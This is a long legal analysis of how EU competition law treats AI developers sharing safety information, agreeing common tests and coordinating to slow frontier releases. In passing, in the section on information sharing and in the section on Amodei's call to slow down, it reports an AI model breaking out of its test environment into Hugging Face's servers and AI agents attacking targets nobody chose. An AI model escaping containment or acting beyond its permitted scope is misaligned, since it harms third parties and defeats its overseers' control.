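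The ports question looks less novel, since it was mainly about how to apply known principles to an unfamiliar arrangement. The Horizontal Guidelines already had chapters on joint purchasing, technical standards and sustainability agreements, and APM Terminals' plan had elements of all three. But the Guidelines did not work through this combination, in which buyers with possibly large market shares both define a product and commit to buying it, or specify how much of their demand such buyers could safely pool.

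If this reading is correct, the Commission applied the novelty test fairly generously, since it could have told APM Terminals to work out a safe volume from the guidelines. Its decision to answer suggests that a request does not need to raise a pure point of law, as long as the applicant identifies a specific step in the analysis that existing guidance leaves unclear.

Each project also served an EU policy, which is one of the factors in the interest test. The link was direct for the ports, where an electric carrier replaces a diesel one, and looser for the cars. Steptoe's *Guidance in Uncharted Territory* describes the group's objective as more efficient licensing of digital technologies, which the supporters expected to help decarbonise transport, advance the move to net-zero emissions and make the car industry more competitive. Cheaper negotiations over mobile patents may help carmakers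 a little, but their effect on emissions must be very small. MLex reported that the Commission nevertheless said the project would help the EU reach its green and digital goals. An applicant does not seem to need a close causal link between its agreement and a policy priority.

The car request was stronger than the ports request on the other factors. The licensing markets are worth billions, and manufacturers in other industries that use connected devices might want to form similar groups. The ports request concerned specialised equipment, although the vehicles are expensive and the same problem could arise with other machinery that companies want to electrify.

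### How the 2026 guidelines absorbed the car answer

On 11 September 2025, two months after issuing the letter to the carmakers and eight days after publishing it, the Commission opened a consultation on new guidelines for technology licensing, with a draft section on licensing groups. It adopted the final text on 16 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines on application of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2026). Officials were probably working on the draft while they considered the carmakers' request, and Steptoe had suggested that the revised rules might cover licensing groups.

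The final section on licensing groups turns most of the letter's answer into general guidance, though it does not cite the letter. A group that deals openly with patent owners and only negotiates licences generally does not restrict competition by object. The group should tell the owners who its members are, and the members should set out in a written agreement what their cooperation covers and how it works. They can reduce the risk of exchanging too much information by communicating through an independent manager, or by sharing data only in anonymous or aggregated form. The Commission also regards a group as less likely to exclude rivals if any manufacturer that meets objective criteria can join.

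The guidelines, however, apply to every industry and do not exclude technologies specific to one sector. A group dealing with such a technology would often have a large share of demand, and its effects would then need a detailed assessment, but it is not ruled out from the start.

The Commission also considers market power unlikely if the members have no more than 15% of demand for the technology and no more than 15% of sales in the markets where they compete. The German carmakers appear to exceed the sales threshold in some markets, so they would not benefit from this presumption. They would have to rely on the detailed argument that had persuaded the authorities, which was that the licences are too small a part of the cost of a car to help the carmakers coordinate.

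The draft guidelines allowed a group to bar its members from negotiating individually for up to six months. ip fray's *European Commission proposes condoning group boycott by implementers of standards* (2025) attacked this in its title. In the final guidelines, the Commission replaced the six-month limit with a period no longer than the joint negotiations are expected to last, and required the patent owner's agreement. A group that restricts its members' freedom to negotiate without that agreement is more likely to raise concerns. Patent owners got part of what they wanted, although they had opposed the whole idea.

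The Commission also stated that its general chapter on joint purchasing no longer applies to licensing groups covered by the new section. These groups now have their own rules, which settles how to classify them, though the rules still resemble those for joint purchasing.

If a group of manufacturers in another industry asked today whether it may negotiate licences jointly, its question would probably fail the novelty test, because the guidelines already set out how to assess this. The group would need a narrower question, such as how to measure its share of demand when different types of customer pay different royalties for the same patents. The guidelines give the general method but do not resolve the critics' objection to how the Commission applied it. The letter still gives the four original applicants the Commission's conditional promise on fines, which the guidelines do not.

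No similar general guidance seems to have replaced the letter to APM Terminals about ports, so that letter remains the better source for companies that want to create demand for a new technology by ordering it together.

### The French wine opinion and later requests

Commentators often mention the two letters together with a third Commission answer from 2025, an opinion on a sustainability agreement in the French wine sector. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* counts the opinion as part of the revival of informal guidance, and Steptoe also discusses all three together. The opinion has a different legal basis, Article 210a of Regulation 1308/2013, the EU's main regulation on agricultural markets. It was the first the Commission had given under that article.

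Article 210a excludes certain agreements from the prohibition in Article 101(1). Farmers may agree, among themselves or with companies further along the supply chain, to apply sustainability standards stricter than the law requires, if any restriction of competition is indispensable to meeting them. Producers can ask the Commission whether their agreement qualifies, and the Commission must reply within four months of receiving a complete request.

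Wine producers therefore did not have to show that their question was new, and the Commission could not cite other priorities as a reason to turn them away. They also benefited from a substantive exception that exists only in agriculture, so port operators, carmakers and software companies cannot use it, however large the public benefit of their agreement. The wine opinion is a sign that the Commission has become more willing to work with companies on sustainability, but it is not a precedent for what the Commission will accept under the 2022 Notice.

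On 22 December 2025, De Brauw still counted two guidance letters and one agricultural opinion. The Commission appears to have issued no third letter in 2026. No refusals have become public either, though the Commission does not have to publish them.

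## Sharing safety information and agreeing common tests for AI

None of the Commission's guidance letters concerns AI, although competing AI developers already cooperate on safety. They exchange information about threats, have tested each other's models, and are planning common standards. To get a letter about any of this, they would have to show that EU law and EU-level guidance do not answer their question clearly enough. That would be difficult for most of today's cooperation, because the Commission has published long chapters of guidance on information exchange and standard-setting.

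### What AI developers do together

AI companies share safety information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. Amazon and Meta are also members. In March 2025 the Forum announced a voluntary information-sharing agreement between its members, but Felstead found very few public details of how it works (*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

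One known use of this information sharing is to detect distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that Chinese developers had been doing this on an industrial scale. According to ICLE, an American research centre for law and economics, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation.

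OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models for safety problems in 2025. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points out that they tested only models already on the market.

The cooperation became more ambitious in September 2026. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The three companies plan to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they wanted to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

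SAFA is intended to support outside tests of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. The founders had not yet decided who could join or whether SAFA would run tests itself.

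### What the companies say they hold back

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that distillation had helped cut the lead of American models from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six months. The information needed to stop it is spread across many companies. He said that because of antitrust law, the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing ways to detect distillation, and had not discussed countermeasures. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which quotes this testimony, adds that employees of leading developers often say in private that their companies' lawyers are the main obstacle to working together.

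Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what safety coordination current antitrust law permits. Felstead suggests that antitrust concerns may also explain why OpenAI and Anthropic left unreleased models out of their joint tests. That is a guess, and a simpler explanation is that few companies want to show a rival their next product.

The other evidence also calls for some caution. The Just Security article was written by people who helped develop a legislative proposal on the subject, and their institute supports the bill that followed in July 2026. The article acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. OpenAI does not seem to regard the law as an obstacle to its talks with Anthropic and Google. It thinks they need no special antitrust exemption, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's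 reporting. Kitson instead reports Lehane as saying that collective safety matters more than getting an exemption.

Meserole and OpenAI could both be right, since talking about safety standards is legally much easier than acting together against another company. But their statements are about American law. The July bill would protect companies from American antitrust claims when they share information about serious AI risks, but it would not affect Article 101. A developer asking the Commission for guidance would need to identify a problem in EU law.

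### An early European analysis

In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) looked for such problems before most of this cooperation existed, and assessed fourteen proposed forms of cooperation under Article 101. Some were for a distant future, such as a promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to building very advanced AI. Others, including information exchange, mutual monitoring and common standards, were meant to build trust in the near term.

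For each form of cooperation, Hua and Belfield asked what competition concerns it might raise and how companies could avoid them or rely on Article 101(3). They concluded that carefully structured cooperation should not raise serious concerns, but warned that uncertainty could put companies off cooperating even if the Commission never opened an investigation.

Hua and Belfield's general conclusion still looks right for the near-term forms of cooperation, but two key texts have changed. The Commission replaced its Horizontal Guidelines in 2023, and the AI Act, which was only a proposal when they wrote, is now law. The new guidelines make it easier to say which forms of information exchange are legally safe, but harder to argue that a question about them is new.

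### Which information rivals may share

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023), the main question about sharing information is whether it is commercially sensitive. Information is sensitive if a company in a competitive market would want to protect it from rivals and sharing it makes them less uncertain about what the company will do. Typical examples are prices, costs, production capacity, customers and plans to enter a market. The Commission does not generally regard non-confidential, industry-wide technical issues as sensitive, and it specifically mentions health and safety matters.

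A developer might find a flaw in open-source software that several companies use to run their models. It could tell the other companies which versions are affected, how an attacker could exploit the flaw, and how to repair it. They would learn nothing about the developer's prices or plans. All of them could protect their customers better and still compete as before.

Now suppose the same developer tells two rivals that it will start training its next model in March, on 200,000 chips, and release it in September. One rival had planned to cut its prices in May to stay ahead, but now knows it can wait until August. In past cases, the Commission has treated exchanges about future capacity and commercial strategy as restrictions by object, so it might not need to prove that prices stayed higher.

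Even if only one company discloses sensitive information, the Commission can presume that competitors who receive it use it, unless they publicly distance themselves from the disclosure or report it to the authorities. A safety researcher who hears a rival's release date in a meeting about cyberattacks should therefore object at once and make sure the minutes record the objection.

Most safety information falls between these two examples. Applying the Guidelines to it gives roughly the following results:

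| Information | What rivals could learn about the company | Likely assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software that many developers use | Nothing about its plans | Not sensitive |
| A way around the safeguards of a released model | A weakness in a current product | Usually acceptable if limited to what others need to protect their own models |
| Accounts and network addresses used in an attack | Possibly the identity of some customers | Acceptable if limited to suspected attackers |
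| A dangerous ability of an unreleased model | Features of a future product, and perhaps its timing | Sensitive, and unclear how much rivals may share |
| Training schedule, computing capacity or release date | What it will sell and when | Sensitive, possibly a restriction by object |

Older information is usually less sensitive. In past cases the Commission treated company data more than a year old as historical, though the right period depends on the market. In AI the period may be shorter because developers replace their models often. This makes it easier to share studies of past incidents, but not warnings about current attacks, which have to be recent to be useful.

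The fourth row of the table is the hardest case. During a safety evaluation in 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other developers would want to know how the model got out of its test environment so that they could secure their own. OpenAI could explain that without saying when it planned to sell the model. But if the danger comes from a new ability of the model itself, a useful warning has to describe that ability. The Commission's list of exchanges that have restricted competition by object includes exchanges about future product characteristics that matter to consumers.

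A company can still argue that the exchange has benefits. Under the Guidelines, these must be proven, specific to the exchange, and large enough to create reasonable doubt about whether the exchange is sufficiently harmful to count as a restriction by object. If they are, the Commission would examine the exchange's actual effects. The Commission has not explained how this test applies when the benefit is a lower risk of a serious accident and the warning includes the sensitive detail. Developers could reasonably ask for a guidance letter on this question, provided they can also explain why telling a public authority or an independent expert would not be enough.

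### Aggregation, trustees and clean teams

The Guidelines recommend several ways to make an exchange safer. The first is to aggregate the data so that nobody can tell which company it came from. This works less well with only a few participants. Suppose three developers report how many chips they will use next year, and an independent body publishes only the total, 900,000. A developer that plans to use 400,000 then knows the other two will use 500,000 between them. The Commission makes an exception for very concentrated markets, where it warns that aggregated data can still help companies coordinate.

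Aggregation also removes much of the detail that makes safety information useful. An engineer cannot repair a flaw knowing only that the industry suffered 40 attacks last month. For most threat reports, it makes more sense to keep the technical details and remove the commercial ones, such as the names of ordinary customers or references to future models.

An independent trustee can do that work by receiving the full report, removing what others do not need, and passing on the rest. The Guidelines now include an example about medical shortages with much the same safeguards as the 2020 letter to Medicines for Europe, so AI developers do not need a new letter to copy those safeguards.

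The Frontier Model Forum could act as the trustee, but using an intermediary does not make a harmful exchange lawful. If a developer gives the Forum its release schedule knowing the Forum will pass it on, the developer and the recipients can infringe Article 101 just as if they had spoken directly. The Forum could also be liable if it knew of their anti-competitive aims and intended to contribute to them.

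A clean team is a small group of employees who may see a rival's information because they have no role in their company's commercial operations and have promised to keep it confidential. Clean teams suit the investigation of an attack, because security staff can share findings without involving the people who set prices. They are less suited to fixing a problem inside a model, because the researchers who train the next model may have to change their methods, and those researchers should not learn about a competitor's plans.

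A related difficulty is that some methods for making models safer also make them better products, such as a technique that stops a model from inventing facts. The Guidelines allow competitors to exchange non-strategic scientific data that benefits consumers, but it is unclear when such a technique becomes strategic. Companies can avoid much of this problem by publishing the method, since information that all competitors and customers can easily access is usually not sensitive.

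Smaller competitors may also fall behind if the largest companies share valuable information only with each other. The Commission's 2022 decision on Insurance Ireland concerned a data exchange whose participants covered 98% of the market. The Forum has no start-ups or smaller companies among its members, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is not a member either. A threat database open only to members could therefore raise concerns even if it contained nothing about prices or plans.

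The usual remedy is to give access on fair, objective, transparent and non-discriminatory conditions. The Forum could charge a reasonable fee, require users to contribute their own reports, and presumably exclude companies that cannot keep the information secure. The rules on access are clear enough that this part would probably not justify a guidance letter.

### Acting together against distillation

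The best precedent for sharing information about distillation is the Commission's example of counterfeit goods. A brand owner finds fake products on a social media platform and asks the platform to pass the seller's name, address and IP address to other platforms. The Commission considers this exchange unlikely to involve commercially sensitive information. The platforms should document the exchange and share sensitive details only when needed to identify the counterfeiter.

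Developers fighting distillation want to exchange very similar information, such as account details, network addresses and patterns of use. They may share it for detection on much the same terms. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt that European law requires as much caution as Meserole described.

Joint countermeasures are harder to justify under competition law, because the suspected distiller is often a competing AI developer. The Slovak banks that agreed to close a company's accounts could not excuse the agreement on the ground that the company lacked a licence. Similarly, AI developers that agreed to close a distiller's accounts could not defend the agreement merely by showing that the distiller had broken their terms of use. They would face less legal risk if each received the evidence and decided for itself whether to act.

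Agreed technical limits raise a different problem, because they could reduce competition for honest customers. If all the leading developers agreed that no account may send more than 10,000 questions a day, distillation would be slower, but developers could no longer compete by offering more generous access. The Guidelines give no example in which competitors restrict their own services to keep another competitor from copying them. A specific plan for such limits could raise a new question, especially if developers acting separately would only move the distiller to the least protected model.

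### Testing each other's models

Tests of released models raise few concerns because any customer can question the model and the companies can publish what they find. Felstead supports such tests partly because a rival's testers may notice dangerous behaviour that the developer's staff have missed.

Testers of an unreleased model also see what their competitor is about to sell. They could form a clean team, but the Commission would probably first ask why a competitor has to run the test. If an independent laboratory could examine both companies' models and give each developer only its own results, the competitor's access would not be indispensable.

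The case for requesting guidance would therefore depend on what the competitor adds to the test. If only a few companies have the expertise to test a very capable model, an independent laboratory may not be a realistic alternative. The companies would still know from the existing rules which question to ask, but they might not know how much access the test could justify. If a suitable laboratory exists, the Commission has little left to clarify.

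### Agreeing on common tests

A test tells developers how to measure a risk, for example whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A standard can add the result that a model should achieve. The Commission generally accepts that competitors may develop standards together if four conditions are met:

1. All competitors in the affected markets can take part in developing the standard.
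2. The procedure is transparent, so that others can follow the work from the start.
3. Nobody has an obligation to comply with the standard.
4. Everyone has effective access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements* shows that these conditions were already in the previous guidelines, so they also applied when Hua and Belfield published their paper. An agreement that does not meet one of them may still be lawful, but the companies have to assess its effects.

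SAFA's three founders would not meet the first condition if they wrote its standards alone. However, the 2023 text gives them some flexibility, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new horizontal guidelines* notes. A small group may begin the work to make quick progress, as long as all competitors can take part at the major milestones. Consulting outsiders and keeping them informed also helps.

The Commission considered a similar arrangement in its 1986 *X/Open Group* decision, in which computer manufacturers were developing common software standards. It found that limited membership restricted competition, because outsiders could not influence the standards or start using them before publication. Members of SAFA would have a similar advantage over outsiders, since they could prepare their models for a test that others had not yet seen. The Commission still allowed the X/Open arrangement, partly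 because the group could not have worked if every willing company had a right to join, and partly because the group was ready to publish its results quickly.

Quick publication causes problems for safety tests, though. A developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to answer them safely without making it safer in general, and a detailed test about biological weapons might be dangerous to publish. SAFA could publish the risks it measures, its procedure and the pass mark, and let an independent tester keep the questions secret. Competitors would then know what they had to achieve but could not check the whole test. The Guidelines do not cover standards that lose their value if everyone can read them, so SAFA could reasonably ask for a guidance letter on whether this arrangement would count as effective access.

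The condition that compliance be voluntary creates a more basic conflict with the companies' plan. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are modelling SAFA on FINRA, the body that regulates American brokers. Brokers that deal with the public have to join FINRA and follow its rules, and a federal agency supervises it. SAFA could not rely on the same public authority. The Commission considers that making a standard obligatory for an industry is in principle not indispensable, and that an agreement to sell only compliant products may even restrict competition by object.

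Developers may therefore agree on how to measure a danger and decide separately what to do about the result. They may not pressure outsiders, for example by urging cloud companies to reject models that have not taken the test. A promise to each other to withhold a model that fails is a form of pacing agreement, which raises much harder questions.

### When a test shuts out smaller rivals

One example in the Guidelines fits AI well. A new company develops a product that performs as well as existing ones. An industry body then writes a safety standard that, without any objective reason, describes the required technology so narrowly that the new product cannot comply. The Commission considers this likely to restrict competition and unlikely to qualify for an exception.

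According to 李, some people in the industry fear that SAFA could become a barrier for competitors, especially developers of open-source models. Many of these developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run the models. If SAFA required every developer to monitor how people use its model and cut off those who abuse it, a developer of downloadable models could not comply.

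The founders would have a better defence than the industry body in the Commission's example, because open and closed models do differ in safety. A developer cannot recall an open model once people have copied it, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards. But the founders keep their most advanced models closed, so they would also benefit from a rule that excluded open ones. A test based on results would be easier to justify. It could measure how much a model helps an attacker after a serious attempt to remove its safeguards, and apply the same limit to every model.

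SAFA would clearly need an objective justification for excluding a type of model. The amount of evidence competitors would need is less clear if the danger has not yet caused harm and experts disagree about its size. A request on this point would have to describe a particular test and its likely effect on open models, since the general principle is already in the Guidelines.

Cost can also exclude smaller companies. If a full set of tests costs €3 million, a developer with annual sales of €10 billion spends 0.03% of its sales on testing, while a start-up with sales of €15 million spends 20%. The Guidelines require certification fees to be reasonable and proportionate to the cost of testing, but this does not help a company that cannot afford that cost. SAFA could reduce the problem by testing only models above a certain level of ability. According to 李, SAFA expects to leave Meta and many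 open-source developers out of its first round, but these developers could still lose customers if buyers came to treat a SAFA certificate as proof of safety.

SAFA should also avoid giving one laboratory the exclusive right to test. The Commission accepts exclusivity for a limited period if the laboratory needs it to recover high start-up costs. In its 1995 decision on Dutch crane hire, the Commission suggested that a ban on hiring cranes from uncertified companies might be acceptable if the certification system was open, independent and transparent and accepted equivalent guarantees from other systems. This would be a good reason to recognise AI tests by government institutes and other qualified laboratories.

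### What the AI Act changes

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable ones) must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers meet these duties. Felstead sees the requirements as a coordinated way to improve safety practices across the industry.

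This gives companies an alternative to some private agreements. Each developer can follow the same public code without promising its rivals anything. A developer can also report an incident to the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, and leave the Office to decide whether others need a warning. The Horizontal Guidelines do not cover technical standards that public bodies prepare under their official powers, so a test written by the AI Office would raise fewer competition law questions than one written by SAFA.

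A duty to report information to an authority does not allow companies to share it with competitors. Under the Guidelines, an exchange made to comply with regulation remains subject to Article 101 if the companies have discretion over it. If three developers copied each other in on their incident reports to the AI Office, they would have to assess that sharing under the ordinary rules on information exchange.

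The code also leaves developers to set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. They may compare their methods and, under the four conditions for standards, develop a common way to measure the risk. If they agree on a risk limit above which none of them will release a model, they can no longer rely on the code to show that they decided independently.

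## Agreeing to slow or withhold AI systems

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on competing AI developers to slow down and asked the US government to let them coordinate. That coordination would also have to comply with Article 101 if it affected sales in Europe. It would be much harder to defend than shared warnings or common tests, because the companies would be deciding together when customers get better products.

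### The call to slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for pacing frontier AI development. The first is that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The second is that the break-in at Hugging Face showed that a group of AI agents could attack targets nobody had chosen for them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

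Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that developers would take enough time to make each model safe, without halting research, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Each company would start by giving evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and their governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian states.

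Competition law is mainly a problem for the agreement between companies, and Amodei concedes that parts of that agreement would be "legally challenging". According to Constantin's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (2026), Amodei wants the US government either to mediate between the companies or to give them a narrow antitrust waiver for their talks.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the same day and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. By that evening the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind had also publicly agreed, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). OpenAI had sounded more cautious in June, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted its view that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group".

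Two days after the essay, Altman added that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). But AI companies did approach Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", a term for established companies protecting themselves from competitors.

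An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), some producers belonged to an export association that was exempt from US antitrust law, and argued that the EU should respect the exemption. The Court of Justice answered that the American law permitted export cartels but did not require them, so the producers could have obeyed both US and EU law.

The Commission cannot waive Article 101, and Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe has "nobody to ask" for a waiver. Developers can, however, ask for the Commission's opinion under the 2022 Notice.

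### When promises become an agreement

Article 101 does not prohibit a developer from delaying its own model, even if others independently do the same. The prohibition applies once developers share an intention to act in a particular way, even without a signed contract or penalties. A concerted practice requires only that contact between competitors reduces the normal uncertainty about what each will do, and that they then act on the market with that knowledge.

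Parallel behaviour alone rarely proves coordination. In its second *Wood Pulp* judgment, in 1993, the Court held that similar pricing proves coordination only if nothing else plausibly explains it. If several AI developers delay their releases after the same alarming incident, the incident is an obvious explanation.

Companies can also coordinate through public statements. The Commission was concerned that container shipping lines were using announcements of future price increases to signal their intentions to each other, and in 2016 it accepted binding commitments from fourteen of them to change the practice.

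The statements of September 2026 were less specific. Anthropic had already promised evaluators access, and OpenAI said it would do the same. A chief executive who agrees that the industry should go slower does not tell rivals which model will be delayed or for how many months.

Four American consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. As Stan explains, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the responses to it as the acceptance, and rely on no internal documents. This evidence would probably not be enough to prove an agreement under EU law. The private talks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been holding for several weeks could create a greater risk, depending on what the companies discussed.

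The wording of a promise to hold back a model affects whether rivals can turn it into an agreement. A company that promises to wait until evaluators approve its model leaves its rivals free to do as they like. If it promises to wait provided that its rivals wait too, it is inviting them to accept, and a rival that does so has made an agreement. Anthropic came close to this in June, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

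Anthropic's more recent measures are safer under competition law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation with "speed limits" on AI that improves itself and describes steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily and alone. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that a 14-day version of the speed limit already applies inside the company. This internal limit is not an agreement, since Anthropic did not make it depend on what others do.

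Six AI companies also signed a White House accord in late September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The companies could hardly cite the accord as a government request to slow down.

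### A worked example

Suppose three leading developers, which together make most of the European sales of the most capable AI models, sign a "release agreement". Under it, none of them will release a model above a stated level of capability until outside evaluators confirm that it has certain safeguards. The level might be the ability to break into a well-protected computer network without human help. The safeguards might include monitoring that reliably detects such attacks and security that keeps thieves from copying the model. The developers may still train models, sell their existing ones and set their own prices.

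It resembles a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares three versions of the scheme under American law:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This raises little concern because the developers have not agreed on anything, but each may doubt that the others will stop.
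- The developers sign a formal agreement to pause. American courts might treat this as a plain restriction of output, which is illegal whatever its benefits.
- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

The release agreement carries the highest risk because it is a formal agreement. Splitting it into separate contracts would do little to reduce the risk under Article 101 if each developer signed because it knew the others were signing. The auditor could also be liable. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court of Justice upheld fines on a Swiss consultancy that had organised meetings for cartels in plastic additives, although it did not sell the additives. An auditor that only tests a model and reports to its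 developer faces much less risk.

Felstead points out that firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating would make a pause work, but would also prove that an agreement exists and what it contains. A looser arrangement would be harder to prove and less likely to hold.

### Limits on production and technical development

Article 101(1)'s examples of prohibited agreements include those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment" (point (b)). The release agreement fits this description closely. It limits what the developers may sell, and it reduces the reward for technical progress because a developer that succeeds first cannot release its model first. It is harder to determine whether the agreement is a restriction by object.

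#### The Irish beef case

*BIDS* (2008) is the closest precedent for an agreement to restrict output in response to a real problem. Irish beef processors had far more capacity than they needed. The ten largest, with about 93% of the market, formed the Beef Industry Development Society and planned to cut the industry's capacity by a quarter. The processors that remained would compensate those that closed their plants.

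The remaining processors would raise the money by paying €2 for each animal up to their usual volume and €11 for each animal above it, which would discourage them from expanding. The companies that left would stay out of Irish beef processing for two years, and nobody could use their sites for beef processing for five years.

The processors argued that they were trying to save an industry in crisis and did not intend to harm competition. The Court of Justice held that these motives did not matter under Article 101(1). The plan prevented each company from deciding for itself whether to stay in the industry and how much to produce, so it was a restriction by object. The processors could argue the plan's benefits only under Article 101(3), and they dropped that claim in 2011 before the Irish courts had ruled on it.

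AI developers could point out that the processors wanted to remove capacity permanently, whereas the release agreement only delays a product until it meets a condition. The agreement also involves no payments and closes no companies. But *BIDS* rules out the simplest defence, that the developers are acting out of concern for safety and not to raise their profits.

#### The car emissions decision

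In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement that covered only technical development. Daimler also took part but avoided a fine by reporting the agreement.

The case concerned diesel cars that inject a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. With a larger tank, a car can use more AdBlue and clean its exhaust better, or go longer between refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the carmakers agreed on tank sizes and refill distances, and shared an understanding of how much AdBlue a car would use on average. Each then knew that the others would not try to clean their exhaust much better than the law required, although they all had the technology to do so. The Commission found that this conduct restricted competition by object.

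AI developers would stress that they would be holding back a dangerous product, whereas the carmakers had held back a safer one. That difference should count when an authority looks at the purpose of the agreement. But the decision shows that competitors can infringe Article 101 by agreeing how far to develop a product, even if they never discuss prices or customers.

It also exposes a risk in the release agreement. If all three developers know that a fixed list of safeguards is enough, each has little commercial reason to do better, so the minimum becomes the standard. They could reduce this risk by stating that each remains free to add safeguards, wait longer or advertise a safer model. A rule against going beyond the list would closely resemble the carmakers' agreement.

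The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation raised no concerns. They could standardise the AdBlue tank's filler opening, discuss quality standards for AdBlue, and jointly develop a software platform to control its dosing. None of these activities determined how clean a car should be. AI developers could similarly agree on a common format for evaluators' reports, set quality standards for evaluators, or build monitoring software together, as long as each decided for itself when to release a model.

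The Commission is usually lenient when the law is genuinely uncertain, but it reduced the carmakers' fines by just 20%, even though it acknowledged that it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. Companies may therefore still be fined for a new type of agreement, especially if it resembles an example in the text of the Treaty.

#### Whether the release agreement is a restriction by object

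The Court of Justice requires an authority to consider an agreement's content, aims and context, not just its form, and to show that the agreement is by its nature sufficiently harmful to competition. The developers could argue that a very capable model without adequate safeguards is an unfinished product, so they have only agreed on when it is ready for sale.

The Commission gives some support to this approach in its 2023 Horizontal Guidelines. If companies show that the main object of their agreement is sustainability, and this raises reasonable doubt about whether the agreement is by nature harmful to competition, the Commission will examine its effects on competition. The Guidelines define sustainability broadly, with examples such as climate protection, human rights and resilient infrastructure. They do not mention AI risk, but the list of examples is not exhaustive.

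An authority would also look at who profits from the agreement. Suppose a developer earns €300 million a month from its best model until a rival releases a better one. If that usually takes four months, the developer earns €1.2 billion, and an agreement that extends the interval to eight months would double this to €2.4 billion. All three developers could sell their old models for longer, which is also what members of an ordinary cartel would want.

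Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company was ahead in the AI race when he called for slowing it down, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei writes that coordination would allow more time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", presumably meaning that no company would have to fall behind because it was careful. A competition authority could read that phrase as describing an agreement between rivals not to overtake each other.

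The Commission would probably treat the release agreement as a restriction by object. This classification is less certain than for the beef plan, because the restraint ends once an outsider decides that a model is safe enough. If the Commission examined effects instead, it would have to ask when each developer would have released its model without the agreement, since the agreement restricts very little if a developer would have waited anyway.

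### Whether Wouters and Meca-Medina help

In a few cases, the Court of Justice has allowed restrictions because they served a public interest, without applying the four conditions of Article 101(3). *Wouters* (2002) concerned a Dutch bar rule that prevented lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The Court accepted that the rule restricted competition, but held that the bar could reasonably consider it necessary to protect lawyers' independence and loyalty to their clients.

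In *Meca-Medina* (2006), two long-distance swimmers challenged their suspension for doping. The Court applied the same reasoning to the anti-doping rules, which restricted athletes but were inherent in fair sport. It would still have struck down rules that went further than necessary.

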